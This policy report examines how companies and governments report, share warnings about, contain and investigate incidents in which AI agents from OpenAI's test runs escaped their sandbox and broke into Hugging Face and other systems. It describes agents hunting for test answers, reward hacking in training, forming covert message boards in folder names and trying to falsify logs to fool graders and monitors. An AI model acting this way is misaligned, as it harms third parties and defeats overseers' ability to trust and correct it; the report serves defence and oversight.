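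There is also no complete patch for a fault in an AI agent. Further training can make a behaviour rarer, but it is hard to prove that the behaviour is gone. OpenAI's remedy in July was to stop running the model. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. It found and shut down another version on 29 July, and it also locked the weights away. That was a sensible response for an internal model, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, because other people have copies.

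Other makers' models may have the same tendency. Both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in the UK test. A coordinator can look up which products share a faulty software component, but there is no component to look up when developers arrive at the same tendency separately by training their models in similar ways. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute notes that a person who reports a flaw in one model isn't checking whether others share it.

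Developers also have less incentive to disclose faults they find themselves. In ordinary disclosure, a maker that withholds a report knows that the finder may eventually publish it anyway. When a developer discovers a dangerous tendency in its own transcripts, it is both finder and maker, so no outsider can set a deadline. If it also assigned CVE numbers for its own products, as JFrog does, it could decide that the tendency did not deserve one.

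Secrecy is also less useful here. It makes sense to keep quiet about a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, because a criminal could copy it. But an agent that tends to break out of sandboxes can do so without a criminal's involvement. Other developers and evaluators most need to know about this tendency because they may already be running similar agents. OpenAI's public announcement was enough to prompt Anthropic to search its own records, without a CVE number.

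Promptly notifying other developers of a tendency like this would probably do more good than issuing a CVE. The notice could include the model's name, the conditions in which the behaviour appeared, how often it appeared, and which controls stopped it. A national response team could distribute the notice, but it would need help from people who study models to judge the quality of the evidence.

### Where to report a model's behaviour

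In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute created the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which takes reports through CERT/CC's ordinary form, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team became fully operational that October and draws on the expertise of network engineers and system administrators as well as machine learning specialists.

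At a security conference in 2024, McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill described their team's first six months or so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports their conclusion that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and that existing cybersecurity processes are mature and should evolve to support AI. This supports having established response teams handle AI flaws. McIlvenny and Touhill also found that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and that good tools for finding flaws did not exist yet. McIlvenny expected that at least 20% of the team's structure would need to change.

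These lessons are useful, but they predate the agents of 2026 by two years and concern a narrower set of problems. McIlvenny's examples of vulnerabilities were traditional software flaws, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning (tricks that make a model malfunction), and flaws that lead to combined cyber and AI attacks. A model that breaks into a company with no adversary involved doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

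CERT/CC manages its cases in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website that replaced its email-based process in 2020. The person who finds a flaw, the affected makers and the coordinators can discuss the case there, and CERT/CC promises them a response within three days. VINCE would suit an unusual AI flaw fairly well, since a coordinator could include several developers in the same discussion.

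The newest route is FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website where anyone can report a flaw, vulnerability or incident. It grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants also wrote *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which proposes standard flaw reports and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send them to the right people. The project's paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that researchers often do not know what to report or where, and that groups that receive reports rarely share them with others who need them.

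A FLARE-AI user fills in one form and chooses who should get it, with options including the Software Engineering Institute, government agencies, incident databases, sites that host models, and developers. If the report goes to VINCE, specialists from CERT/CC and AISIRT review it. They can then alert other companies that may have the same flaw and, where appropriate, issue a CVE number.

FLARE-AI might have helped the volunteers who searched for stray agents in September but often could not tell who was running them. They could have sent one report to several developers at once and asked whose agents these were. FLARE-AI is much less useful when the only evidence is in a developer's own records.

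It is also too early to say how well the system works. Its makers do not appear to have released usage figures, and MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* calls it "a working demo".

CERT/CC announced that CISA would launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and would require people to use it for all reports to CISA after 17 November. Carnegie Mellon describes FLARE-AI as connected to the older VINCE, which remains available for contacting CERT/CC. Unless FLARE-AI also connects to the new platform, a report filed through FLARE-AI may reach CERT/CC without prompting CISA to act.

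### The clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the government 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The order puts the Treasury in charge and requires it to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help distribute patches in order of urgency.

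The administration launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already started to take in and rank flaws, but the launch statement gave no figures.

Accounts differ on how the clearinghouse fits with VINCE. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, reports come in through VINCE. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) quotes CISA guidance that people should continue to use VINCE for traditional disclosures. CISA also says it helps run the clearinghouse, a larger role than the order's wording suggests.

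The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were mostly sceptical. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it weeded out false and duplicate reports before they reached software makers. But she warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. She also pointed out that researchers and companies have built trust with CERT/CC over decades and have working relationships with CISA, but have neither with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships, because Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities.

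The clearinghouse's funding is also uncertain. The Treasury had not specifically requested any for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Moussouris's point about trust seems the most serious, because nobody has to send Gold Eagle anything. The Treasury's leadership makes some sense for banks, which were among the first companies to use AI to search for flaws in their systems, but less for a volunteer who maintains free software and has never dealt with the Treasury.

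The flaws in Artifactory are a good example of what Gold Eagle is for. AI agents discovered them, and customers that ran their own copies had to install the fix themselves. A clearinghouse could help a hospital or a small bank decide how urgent the fix is. But Gold Eagle is not a place to report break-ins by agents. Wiley Rein advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. The order also limits the clearinghouse to "software vulnerabilities", and nothing in its list of tasks suggests it would take a report about how a model tends to behave.

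The order also tells agencies to develop classified tests of how capable models are at cyber operations, and to offer developers a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to the most capable ones. Those tests would measure a model's abilities, not whether it would use them without being asked. The early access, which lasts up to 30 days, is tied to a planned release, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

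## Sharing warnings about agents between companies and governments

A patch protects only the software it fixes, and it can take weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, other organisations need to know what an intrusion looked like so that they can check their own systems. Companies and governments exchange such warnings every day, but most of their arrangements are designed for firms reporting what an outsider did to them. These arrangements suit attacks by criminals who use agents much better than intrusions by a company's own agents.

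### How a warning travels

A typical warning lists indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an intruder. If a bank finds malicious software sending its data to an unfamiliar internet address, it can pass on the address and a fingerprint of the file. Other banks then search their own records for both, mostly with automated tools.

The sender also decides how far the warning may spread, and usually marks this with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The labels have no legal force, but a company that ignores them will probably stop receiving warnings. The last column shows how the labels might have applied in July 2026.

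| Label | Who may see the warning | Information from July it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | Which users' credentials the agents had taken |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | The name of OpenAI's package server |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | An Artifactory flaw with no patch yet |
| GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | How the agents behaved inside Hugging Face's systems |
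| CLEAR | Anyone | Hugging Face's public disclosure |

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a body through which firms in one sector exchange threat warnings. The financial services ISAC has members in more than seventy countries, according to a report on detecting malicious agents by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the think tank IAPS.

AI does not yet have a government-backed centre of this kind. The White House proposed one in its 2025 AI Action Plan, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, reported only an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that agencies were circulating a draft plan and that Andersen hoped to keep the industry from setting up a rival group. Mittelsteadt and colleagues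 still described the centre as a proposal in May, and it does not appear to have opened since.

The nearest substitute is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that admits only companies able to develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale. OpenAI is a member. Hugging Face, the victim, mainly hosts other people's models and probably would not qualify, so a warning shared only within the Forum would not have reached it.

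CISA's main channel to industry is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it set up in 2021 to plan and share information with companies. In 2024, the Collaborative ran CISA's first exercise for an AI security incident. SecurityWeek reported that Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wanted to build on the exercise to help organisations secure their AI systems. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and flaws, what protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information (CISA, 2025).

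The playbook is useful preparation, but companies use it voluntarily. CISA has since added ANCHOR-CI, another framework for working with industry. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a way to expand information sharing on critical infrastructure.

### The legal protection for sharing

A company that shares a warning may worry that customers whose data appears in the warning will sue, or that it will be accused of colluding with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of that risk in the United States. If a company follows the Act's rules, it has a defence against lawsuits over the sharing itself, and it can exchange threat information with a competitor without breaking antitrust law. Before sharing, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the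 threat.

A permanent exchange of warnings is hard to build on the Act because Congress renews it for a few months at a time. Congress has let it lapse twice, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

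Even when it is in force, the Act protects companies only for sharing information, not for the conduct that the information reveals. If OpenAI had sent Hugging Face a full account of the break-in under the Act, Hugging Face could still have sued over it. The government may also use what it receives to prosecute certain crimes, including offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The 2015 Act therefore does little for a company that needs to report its own agent, though it helps a lot when a company warns others about someone else's.

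The law's definition of a threat could also cause problems, because it refers to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security of a system or its information. A cautious lawyer might ask whether an agent looking for clues about a test is making such an effort. A court would probably decide that breaking into a private database counts, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

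### Warnings about attack tools built from agents

The existing channels work best when the attacker is human. On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", attack tools built from AI agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five of them, including ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI. CISA writes that it has "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

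This is good evidence that a national response team can take on incidents in which agents do much of the work, but not of how well CISA handled them. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

CISA found that the tools let attackers go after more organisations, and do it faster, but do not change their tactics or the flaws they look for. Greig reports that Canadian officials have dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. At that speed, a warning that takes a day to reach the next victim may come too late.

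Most of CISA's advice is familiar: patch quickly, take unnecessary systems off the internet, and give each account as little access as possible. CISA also gives some advice that is more specific to agents, telling defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped running, and to decide in advance who may take emergency action.

CISA's alert contains no indicators of compromise, but links to notices from the FBI, the British and Canadian national response teams, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft had published its notice about ARTEX on 6 November, 24 days before the alert. A company with millions of customers will often see a new tool first. The national team can then confirm the danger and warn organisations that do not read Microsoft's blog.

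Much of this advice would also help against a stray agent. CISA advises organisations to practise responding when passwords and other secrets are exposed, and OpenAI's agents used credentials that people had left exposed online. A defender can follow the advice without knowing who or what is behind an intrusion. But the alert is about malicious use and has no guidance for a company that discovers its own agent attacking someone else.

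### Evidence that is hard to share

Indicators such as file fingerprints go out of date quickly when an intruder can rewrite its own tools. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the example of PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour, so the file has changed by the time another company receives its fingerprint.

One proposal is for warnings about agents to give low priority to addresses and fingerprints, and to focus on the attacker's techniques, tools and order of actions, which are harder to change. CISA's finding that tactics have stayed the same supports this approach, at least for now.

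Some descriptions of this kind appeared in July. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs that an agent is acting, including many parallel actions, pointless repetition, routes that a human attacker would not take, and made-up log entries. These signs can help a victim recognise an agent but do not identify its owner.

A simple indicator, such as the name of OpenAI's package server, can do that. Such a name would rank low on a list of clues about a skilled attacker, who could easily change or hide it, but OpenAI's agents had not hidden the server's name. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are concerned with attackers who want to avoid detection, so their case against simple indicators is weaker for unintended intrusions.

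Transcripts are the best evidence of why an agent acted, but they are also the hardest to share because they contain private data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest looking into secure multi-party computation and similar techniques, which let several organisations analyse their data together without showing one another the raw records. These techniques might reveal that the same stolen password appears in two companies' data. They seem less useful for working out why an agent acted, because somebody has to read what it wrote.

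The 2015 Act clearly covers some parts of a transcript, such as the commands an agent used to get past a security control, which are threat information. It may not cover other parts, such as the agent's thoughts on how a test would score its answers, although those thoughts explained the attack in July.

### Whether a common channel would have helped in July

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations on 20 July through stolen credentials and the name of OpenAI's package server. A shared warning channel might have brought the server's name to OpenAI sooner, but it would have been little help with the credentials.

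Hugging Face could have circulated a scrambled list of the compromised accounts, which other companies could check without learning any passwords. But OpenAI would have had nothing to compare with the list until it searched its agents' stored files on 20 July.

OpenAI's staff would have recognised the server's name without a search. If Hugging Face already had the name when it announced the break-in on 16 July, a restricted notice could have linked the investigations up to four days sooner. If it had the name on 11 July, a notice could have linked them nine days sooner, and OpenAI might have stopped the attack while it was still under way. But Hugging Face may have found the name only just before 20 July, in which case a notice would have saved almost no time.

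The notice would also have had to reach OpenAI, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Relatively few organisations were running agents capable of such an attack, so a national response team could have called the leading developers in an afternoon and asked whether any of them recognised the server.

The two companies were already in touch, because OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, but nobody made the connection. The problem was probably that nobody had a reason to ask OpenAI about its own agents, rather than that the companies lacked a way to communicate.

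### Proposals for alerts, identifiers and an exchange

Mittelsteadt and colleagues published their proposals in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Covino and colleagues, in a later memo on the attack, recommend three of these proposals to policymakers: a common standard for alerts, identifiers for agents, and an exchange among the companies that provide models and computing power.

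The alert standard responds to weaknesses in what AI companies now publish about attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code agent to attack about thirty organisations, and that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that Anthropic did not explain how it measured that share. They add that companies often name a product without giving the model's version, leave out how attackers got round its safeguards, and publish long after the attack.

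The proposed standard would define terms such as "AI agent", set expectations for speed, and require alerts to include the model's version, the tools it used and the degree of automation. Alerts would be public and machine-readable, so that a small company could use them without joining any organization. An industry group would write the first version, and a body such as NIST or FIRST might take over later.

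They acknowledge that hostile agents could read the alerts and adapt, and that companies might ignore the standard. The case for public alerts still looks strong after July, when OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. A notice confined to one sector might not have done so.

An agent identifier is a credential that an AI agent presents along with information about its model, its permissions and the organisation responsible for it. Others can check the credential against a registry. Mittelsteadt and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent that submits a claim to an insurer and then requests records it has no permission to see. The insurer blocks the agent, calls the hospital and warns other healthcare companies about that identifier.

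The use of agent identifiers would start in critical infrastructure, where governments could require operators to demand them. Identifiers have fairly severe limits. Attackers will not register models they run privately, they can steal identifiers from others, and an agent that uses an ordinary web browser may look like a person.

The 2026 incidents give a mixed picture of how much identifiers would help:

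- **Hugging Face:** The agents escaped through a flaw and used other people's credentials, so they probably would not have presented an identifier.
- **Anthropic's tests:** Claude had an ordinary internet connection, so Anthropic could have attached an identifier to its traffic. The victims would have known whom to call, if they had noticed the traffic.
- **DseWiki:** OpenAI allowed its agents to read the web, so an identifier could have accompanied their requests. But a 25-year-old hobby wiki is not critical infrastructure, and its software would have needed an update to show the identifier to the moderator.

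Under the most ambitious proposal, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, model developers and cloud providers would pool signs of malicious agents, warn the organisations at risk and eventually coordinate action to stop attacks. The reasoning is that attackers can split a job between several models, so that each provider sees only a harmless-looking piece. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which two models together produced malicious code in 43% of attempts, compared with 3% with either model alone.

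Proponents of a separate exchange for these warnings argue that existing bodies are poorly suited to the job. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are organized by sector and national response teams by country, but an agent can attack across sectors and borders. National teams would remain outside the exchange but would supply it with information and distribute its alerts.

Two existing programmes have been proposed as models for sharing these warnings. The Global Signal Exchange, which shares signs of online fraud, has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the recipient. In the other programme, which covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, electric utilities automatically send data about their network traffic to a central body. These figures show that companies will share data on a large scale,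 but they don't measure how much crime the sharing prevents.

Such an exchange could easily have missed the July agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing sensors where customers' requests enter a provider's systems, but OpenAI was running its agents in an internal test. To detect such agents, the exchange would need data from inside developers' research networks, which companies are especially reluctant to let outsiders see. Covino and colleagues want the government to learn more about models that companies use only internally, partly by extending the voluntary arrangements under Executive Order 14409 to those models.

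### Why companies might keep quiet

A company whose agent has broken into someone else's systems has reason not to tell anyone, since a warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability and legal discovery, in which an opponent in court can demand a company's records, among the questions that remained unresolved after July. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the German-language wiki for weeks without disclosing it.

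The successful exchanges are weaker evidence on this point than they appear, because banks and utilities share information about people who attack them or their customers, without having to admit to being the attacker themselves.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues reply that governments should consider liability protection or a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies that meet set conditions. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would leave the victim to pay for the damage. A better rule would keep the warning out of court but let the victim sue and demand the underlying records. The 2022 reporting law, CIRCIA, already treats companies' reports to CISA in roughly this way. This would make it safer to send a quick warning that might contain mistakes, but a company that expects to lose a lawsuit would still prefer that the victim never found out.

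Companies also have reasons to disclose incidents. Each benefits from the others' warnings, and a secret may come out anyway, as it did when volunteers found the wiki. Anthropic published its three incidents within about a week of discovering them. But nobody can count the incidents companies have kept to themselves, so the known disclosures are weak evidence of how often companies disclose.

Current American efforts focus on getting victims to report attacks. On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). On 1 December, the FBI's director promoted a programme called Countershift, which aims partly to streamline reporting (Zurier, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, 2026). CISA has been absent from public discussion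 of the task force, and experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

More reports from victims would help with ARTEX and similar tools, but they would not have revealed the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records, because the victims it contacted had noticed nothing. For cases like those, a promise of legal protection probably has to come with a duty to report.

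## Containing and investigating an incident caused by an agent

Reporting an incident and warning others do not stop the agent or repair the damage. After an unintended intrusion, the affected organisation has to remove the agent, rebuild its systems and work out what happened. The originating organisation has to find the agent, shut it down and learn why it broke in. In July, Hugging Face expelled OpenAI's agents several days before OpenAI knew there was anything to look for.

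### Removing the agent from the victim's systems

Most of Hugging Face's response resembled the usual response to a human intruder. According to its disclosure, the company closed the two weaknesses in its dataset-processing system that had let the agents run their own code. It then removed the agents from its clusters (groups of servers that work together) and rebuilt the compromised machines. It cancelled the credentials it knew the agents had touched and began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked that its published software was clean, because tampered software would have spread the compromise to its users.

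Replacing credentials mattered even more than usual, because shutting out one agent achieves little if others have the same password. According to OpenAI, the agents had taken credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system, and posted some of what they found on a message board that other agents could read.

The agents also controlled the servers through Hugging Face's own website. A small program they had installed checked a public dataset there every five seconds for new commands, then uploaded its results to the same place. Responders often begin by blocking traffic to an unfamiliar address, but here the address belonged to the victim. But Hugging Face could take the dataset down itself, without needing help from a foreign hosting company.

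The affected organisation's own staff can do all this if they know how, and so can a security firm they hire. A national response team can advise them or lend them analysts, but it would rarely arrive in time to remove the agent. In July, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. CISA wants organisations to authorise emergency measures in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). That is sensible, because responders should not have to find a director outside working hours to get permission to disconnect a server.

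### Reconstructing events with AI

The victim next has to work out what the intruder did. Hugging Face gave its own AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The log was full of working attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's own systems.

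Hugging Face wants providers to keep their filters, and advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is good advice for a company with powerful computers, but a small hospital doesn't have them and may not have anyone who could set up the model. A national response team could keep a tested model on government machines and use it to analyse victims' logs. It could also ask commercial providers to let verified responders past the filters, though criminals would surely try to pose as responders.

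The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that defenders can use generative AI to process large amounts of network information quickly.

A fast reconstruction is useful only if it is accurate. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its AI-assisted analysis, but OpenAI's later report provides a partial check because it draws on logs from the attacking side. Both accounts describe the same main route. A malicious dataset exploited a flaw that let text in its configuration run as code, which gave the attacker control of a server and then access to several clusters. The AI-assisted analysis therefore seems to have got the essentials right.

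Hugging Face was less successful at identifying what had attacked it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model whose developer had switched off some safeguards for a test, but Hugging Face suggested either a commercial model with its safety rules bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Its staff could hardly have worked out the actual source from their own logs.

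### Stopping the agent at its source

OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July with an alert about unusual requests involving logins and permissions on its research systems. Staff traced the requests to an ExploitGym run. The table gives the main steps that followed, most of them on 20 July.

| Step | What OpenAI did | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the runs | Ended active ExploitGym runs, then blocked the test from starting at all | The originating organisation |
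| Remove the agents' footholds | Shut down six pods (small units of running software) that the agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts | The originating organisation, or a hired firm with access |
| Break up the message board | Disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used to communicate | The originating organisation, or a hired firm with access |
| Cut the routes out | Denied all outbound network access at first, and later removed the package server from the research sandboxes | The originating organisation |
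| Rebuild | Wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage | The originating organisation, or a hired firm with access |
| Lock up the model | Moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the other available copies and began changing the encryption keys | Whoever holds the weights, usually the developer |
| Clean up outside | Saved and then removed files that agents had left on another company's storage service | The originating organisation with the storage company, perhaps through a national response team |

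A national response team could do almost none of this itself. It has no access to a developer's research network and, in the United States, the EU and the UK, no power to demand it. It could take on the last step, because response teams regularly ask companies to take down malicious files and know whom to contact at a storage provider in another country. OpenAI managed without such help, but it is large and well known. A small evaluator whose agent had left stolen passwords on five websites might struggle to get a reply from the companies that run them.

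The order of these steps matters because deleting files before copying them can destroy evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files it had saved from the outside storage account. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, which was one of the first signs that the companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files instead of saving them, they would have destroyed one of the best clues. A response team might help a smaller company most by calling to tell it to copy all its files before deleting any.

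OpenAI took longer to lock down the model than to stop the test. It did not halt all training and use of the research model and its derivatives until 25 July, and four days later it found another version from the same family still running. A company with many teams can evidently lose track of where its models are. OpenAI was right to lock the weights away instead of deleting them, since investigators may need to run the model again.

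### Why evicting an agent may not be enough

A human intruder who wants to return often leaves a back door, such as a hidden program or a spare account. Responders look for it, remove it and watch for another attempt. This method assumes the intruder who returns is the one who left the back door.

On 19 July, OpenAI agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. The later agents had not taken part in the earlier intrusion. A clean-up therefore has to cover everything another agent could find and use, including notes, keys and half-finished tools.

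A model trained during an incident can also repeat the behaviour after the affected systems are rebuilt. OpenAI brought a rebuilt package server online early on 6 July, after removing the shared credentials and blocking the routes that agents had used. Less than 47 hours later, agents were back on the internet through another flaw. By that afternoon they had a new message board, this time with messages written in folder names. OpenAI notes that the model behind many of these agents had gone through training while the earlier message board was running, and that training had reinforced improvised communication in some cases. The agents were therefore probably already inclined to look for one another when they began using the rebuilt server.

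This makes the decision to restart especially important. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, its repair was reasonable by ordinary standards, because responders had closed the known holes and rebuilt the server. But they could not learn from any repair to the server whether the same agents would look for new holes.

### Finding out why the agent did it

Engineers investigating an incident caused by an agent need to know the agent's motive so they can judge whether the model will do the same thing again on a different server. After expelling a human intruder, a company can usually leave the motive to the police. OpenAI's explanation of the motive drew on evidence that a response team would not normally have.

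OpenAI started its investigation with the transcripts, using AI to review the reasoning in millions of past runs. It found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is strong evidence that impossible tasks were part of why the agents left the sandbox. Agents that had more time to reason were also more likely to join the board.

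OpenAI could also run experiments. It built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, then gave the model the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its public products. In preliminary results, the rate of attacks could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. If that holds up, much of the danger came from running the model without those instructions and controls, and adding them is fairly easy. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, so an outsider should repeat the experiment, which would require access to both the model and the test.

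OpenAI's training records covered an earlier period. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the setup, got hold of the original and copied it exactly, and the training process rewarded it for a correct answer. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Investigators could not have discovered this by studying Hugging Face's servers.

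Reading transcripts also takes judgement. METR's investigators and OpenAI both studied the July agents' reasoning, but one explained the attack as an attempt to understand the scorer and the other as a search for answers. A company that thinks the agents were trying to understand the scorer would look closely at what agents think about it, while a company that thinks they were searching for answers might settle for hiding the answers better.

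Investigators also have to know whether they can trust the transcript. Some of the models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated grader. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to falsify the record of an agent's tool use, but that none of them changed the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is reassuring, though it covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed.

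When the originating organisation is not the developer, the evidence is split between the two. A company that bought its agent may have the transcripts but not the weights or training records. Even the UK AI Security Institute, which knows far more about models than an ordinary customer, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate its own test.

### The skills a response needs

OpenAI concluded from the events of July that agents' behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It now wants specialists in alignment (making models act as their developers intend), safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). A national response team would need most of these skills, or reliable access to people who have them.

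| Skill | What it is for | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Network and cloud forensics | Tracing the intrusion and finding every foothold | Security firms, large technology companies, well-staffed national response teams |
| Analysis of software flaws | Understanding how the agent got in and who else is exposed | Software makers, security firms, national response teams |
| AI-assisted log analysis | Getting through thousands of events in hours | Technology companies, and response teams with a suitable model |
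| Reading transcripts | Working out what the agent was trying to do | Developers, independent evaluators, AI safety institutes |
| Experiments on the model | Testing whether it would do the same again | Developers, and outsiders to whom they give access |
| Knowledge of how the model was trained | Finding what encouraged the behaviour | The developer |

The first two rows are traditional strengths of a response team. CISA, however, has had trouble keeping the staff for even those.

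### CISA's capacity

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026. Its chief AI officer had left in 2025, and nobody had replaced her. When Anthropic began giving government agencies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, CISA was not among the first to get it. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew who at CISA to share threat information with, which is a serious problem for an agency whose main job is coordination.

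Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, thought CISA lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers on how the threat was changing. Most of the other critics in the article were former officials, members of the opposition or anonymous, so their criticism may be partly political. But the staff losses aren't in dispute. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, put them at nearly 1,000 people. Democrats in Congress asked the GAO in August to investigate how the losses had affected CISA's work.

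The agency's position has improved somewhat since May. It received full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, though it still lacked clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By early July it was reportedly using Mythos to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). This work gives staff valuable practice with a powerful model, but it does not teach them to work out why a model misbehaved. Access to an Anthropic product also would not have let CISA examine OpenAI's research model.

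Hiring has been slow. In late June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs and said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). By September, CISA had hired about 250 people who were still waiting for security clearances. Even if they all start, they will replace only about a quarter of those who left. Acting director Nick Andersen's priorities for new staff included cybersecurity, infrastructure security, emergency communications and the agency's operational division. AI was not a separate priority, though some of the recruits may know about AI models.

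CISA also lacks a permanent director. In November, after the post had been empty for nearly 22 months, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief at the software company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). Nine days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that a Democratic and a Republican senator planned to hold up the nomination.

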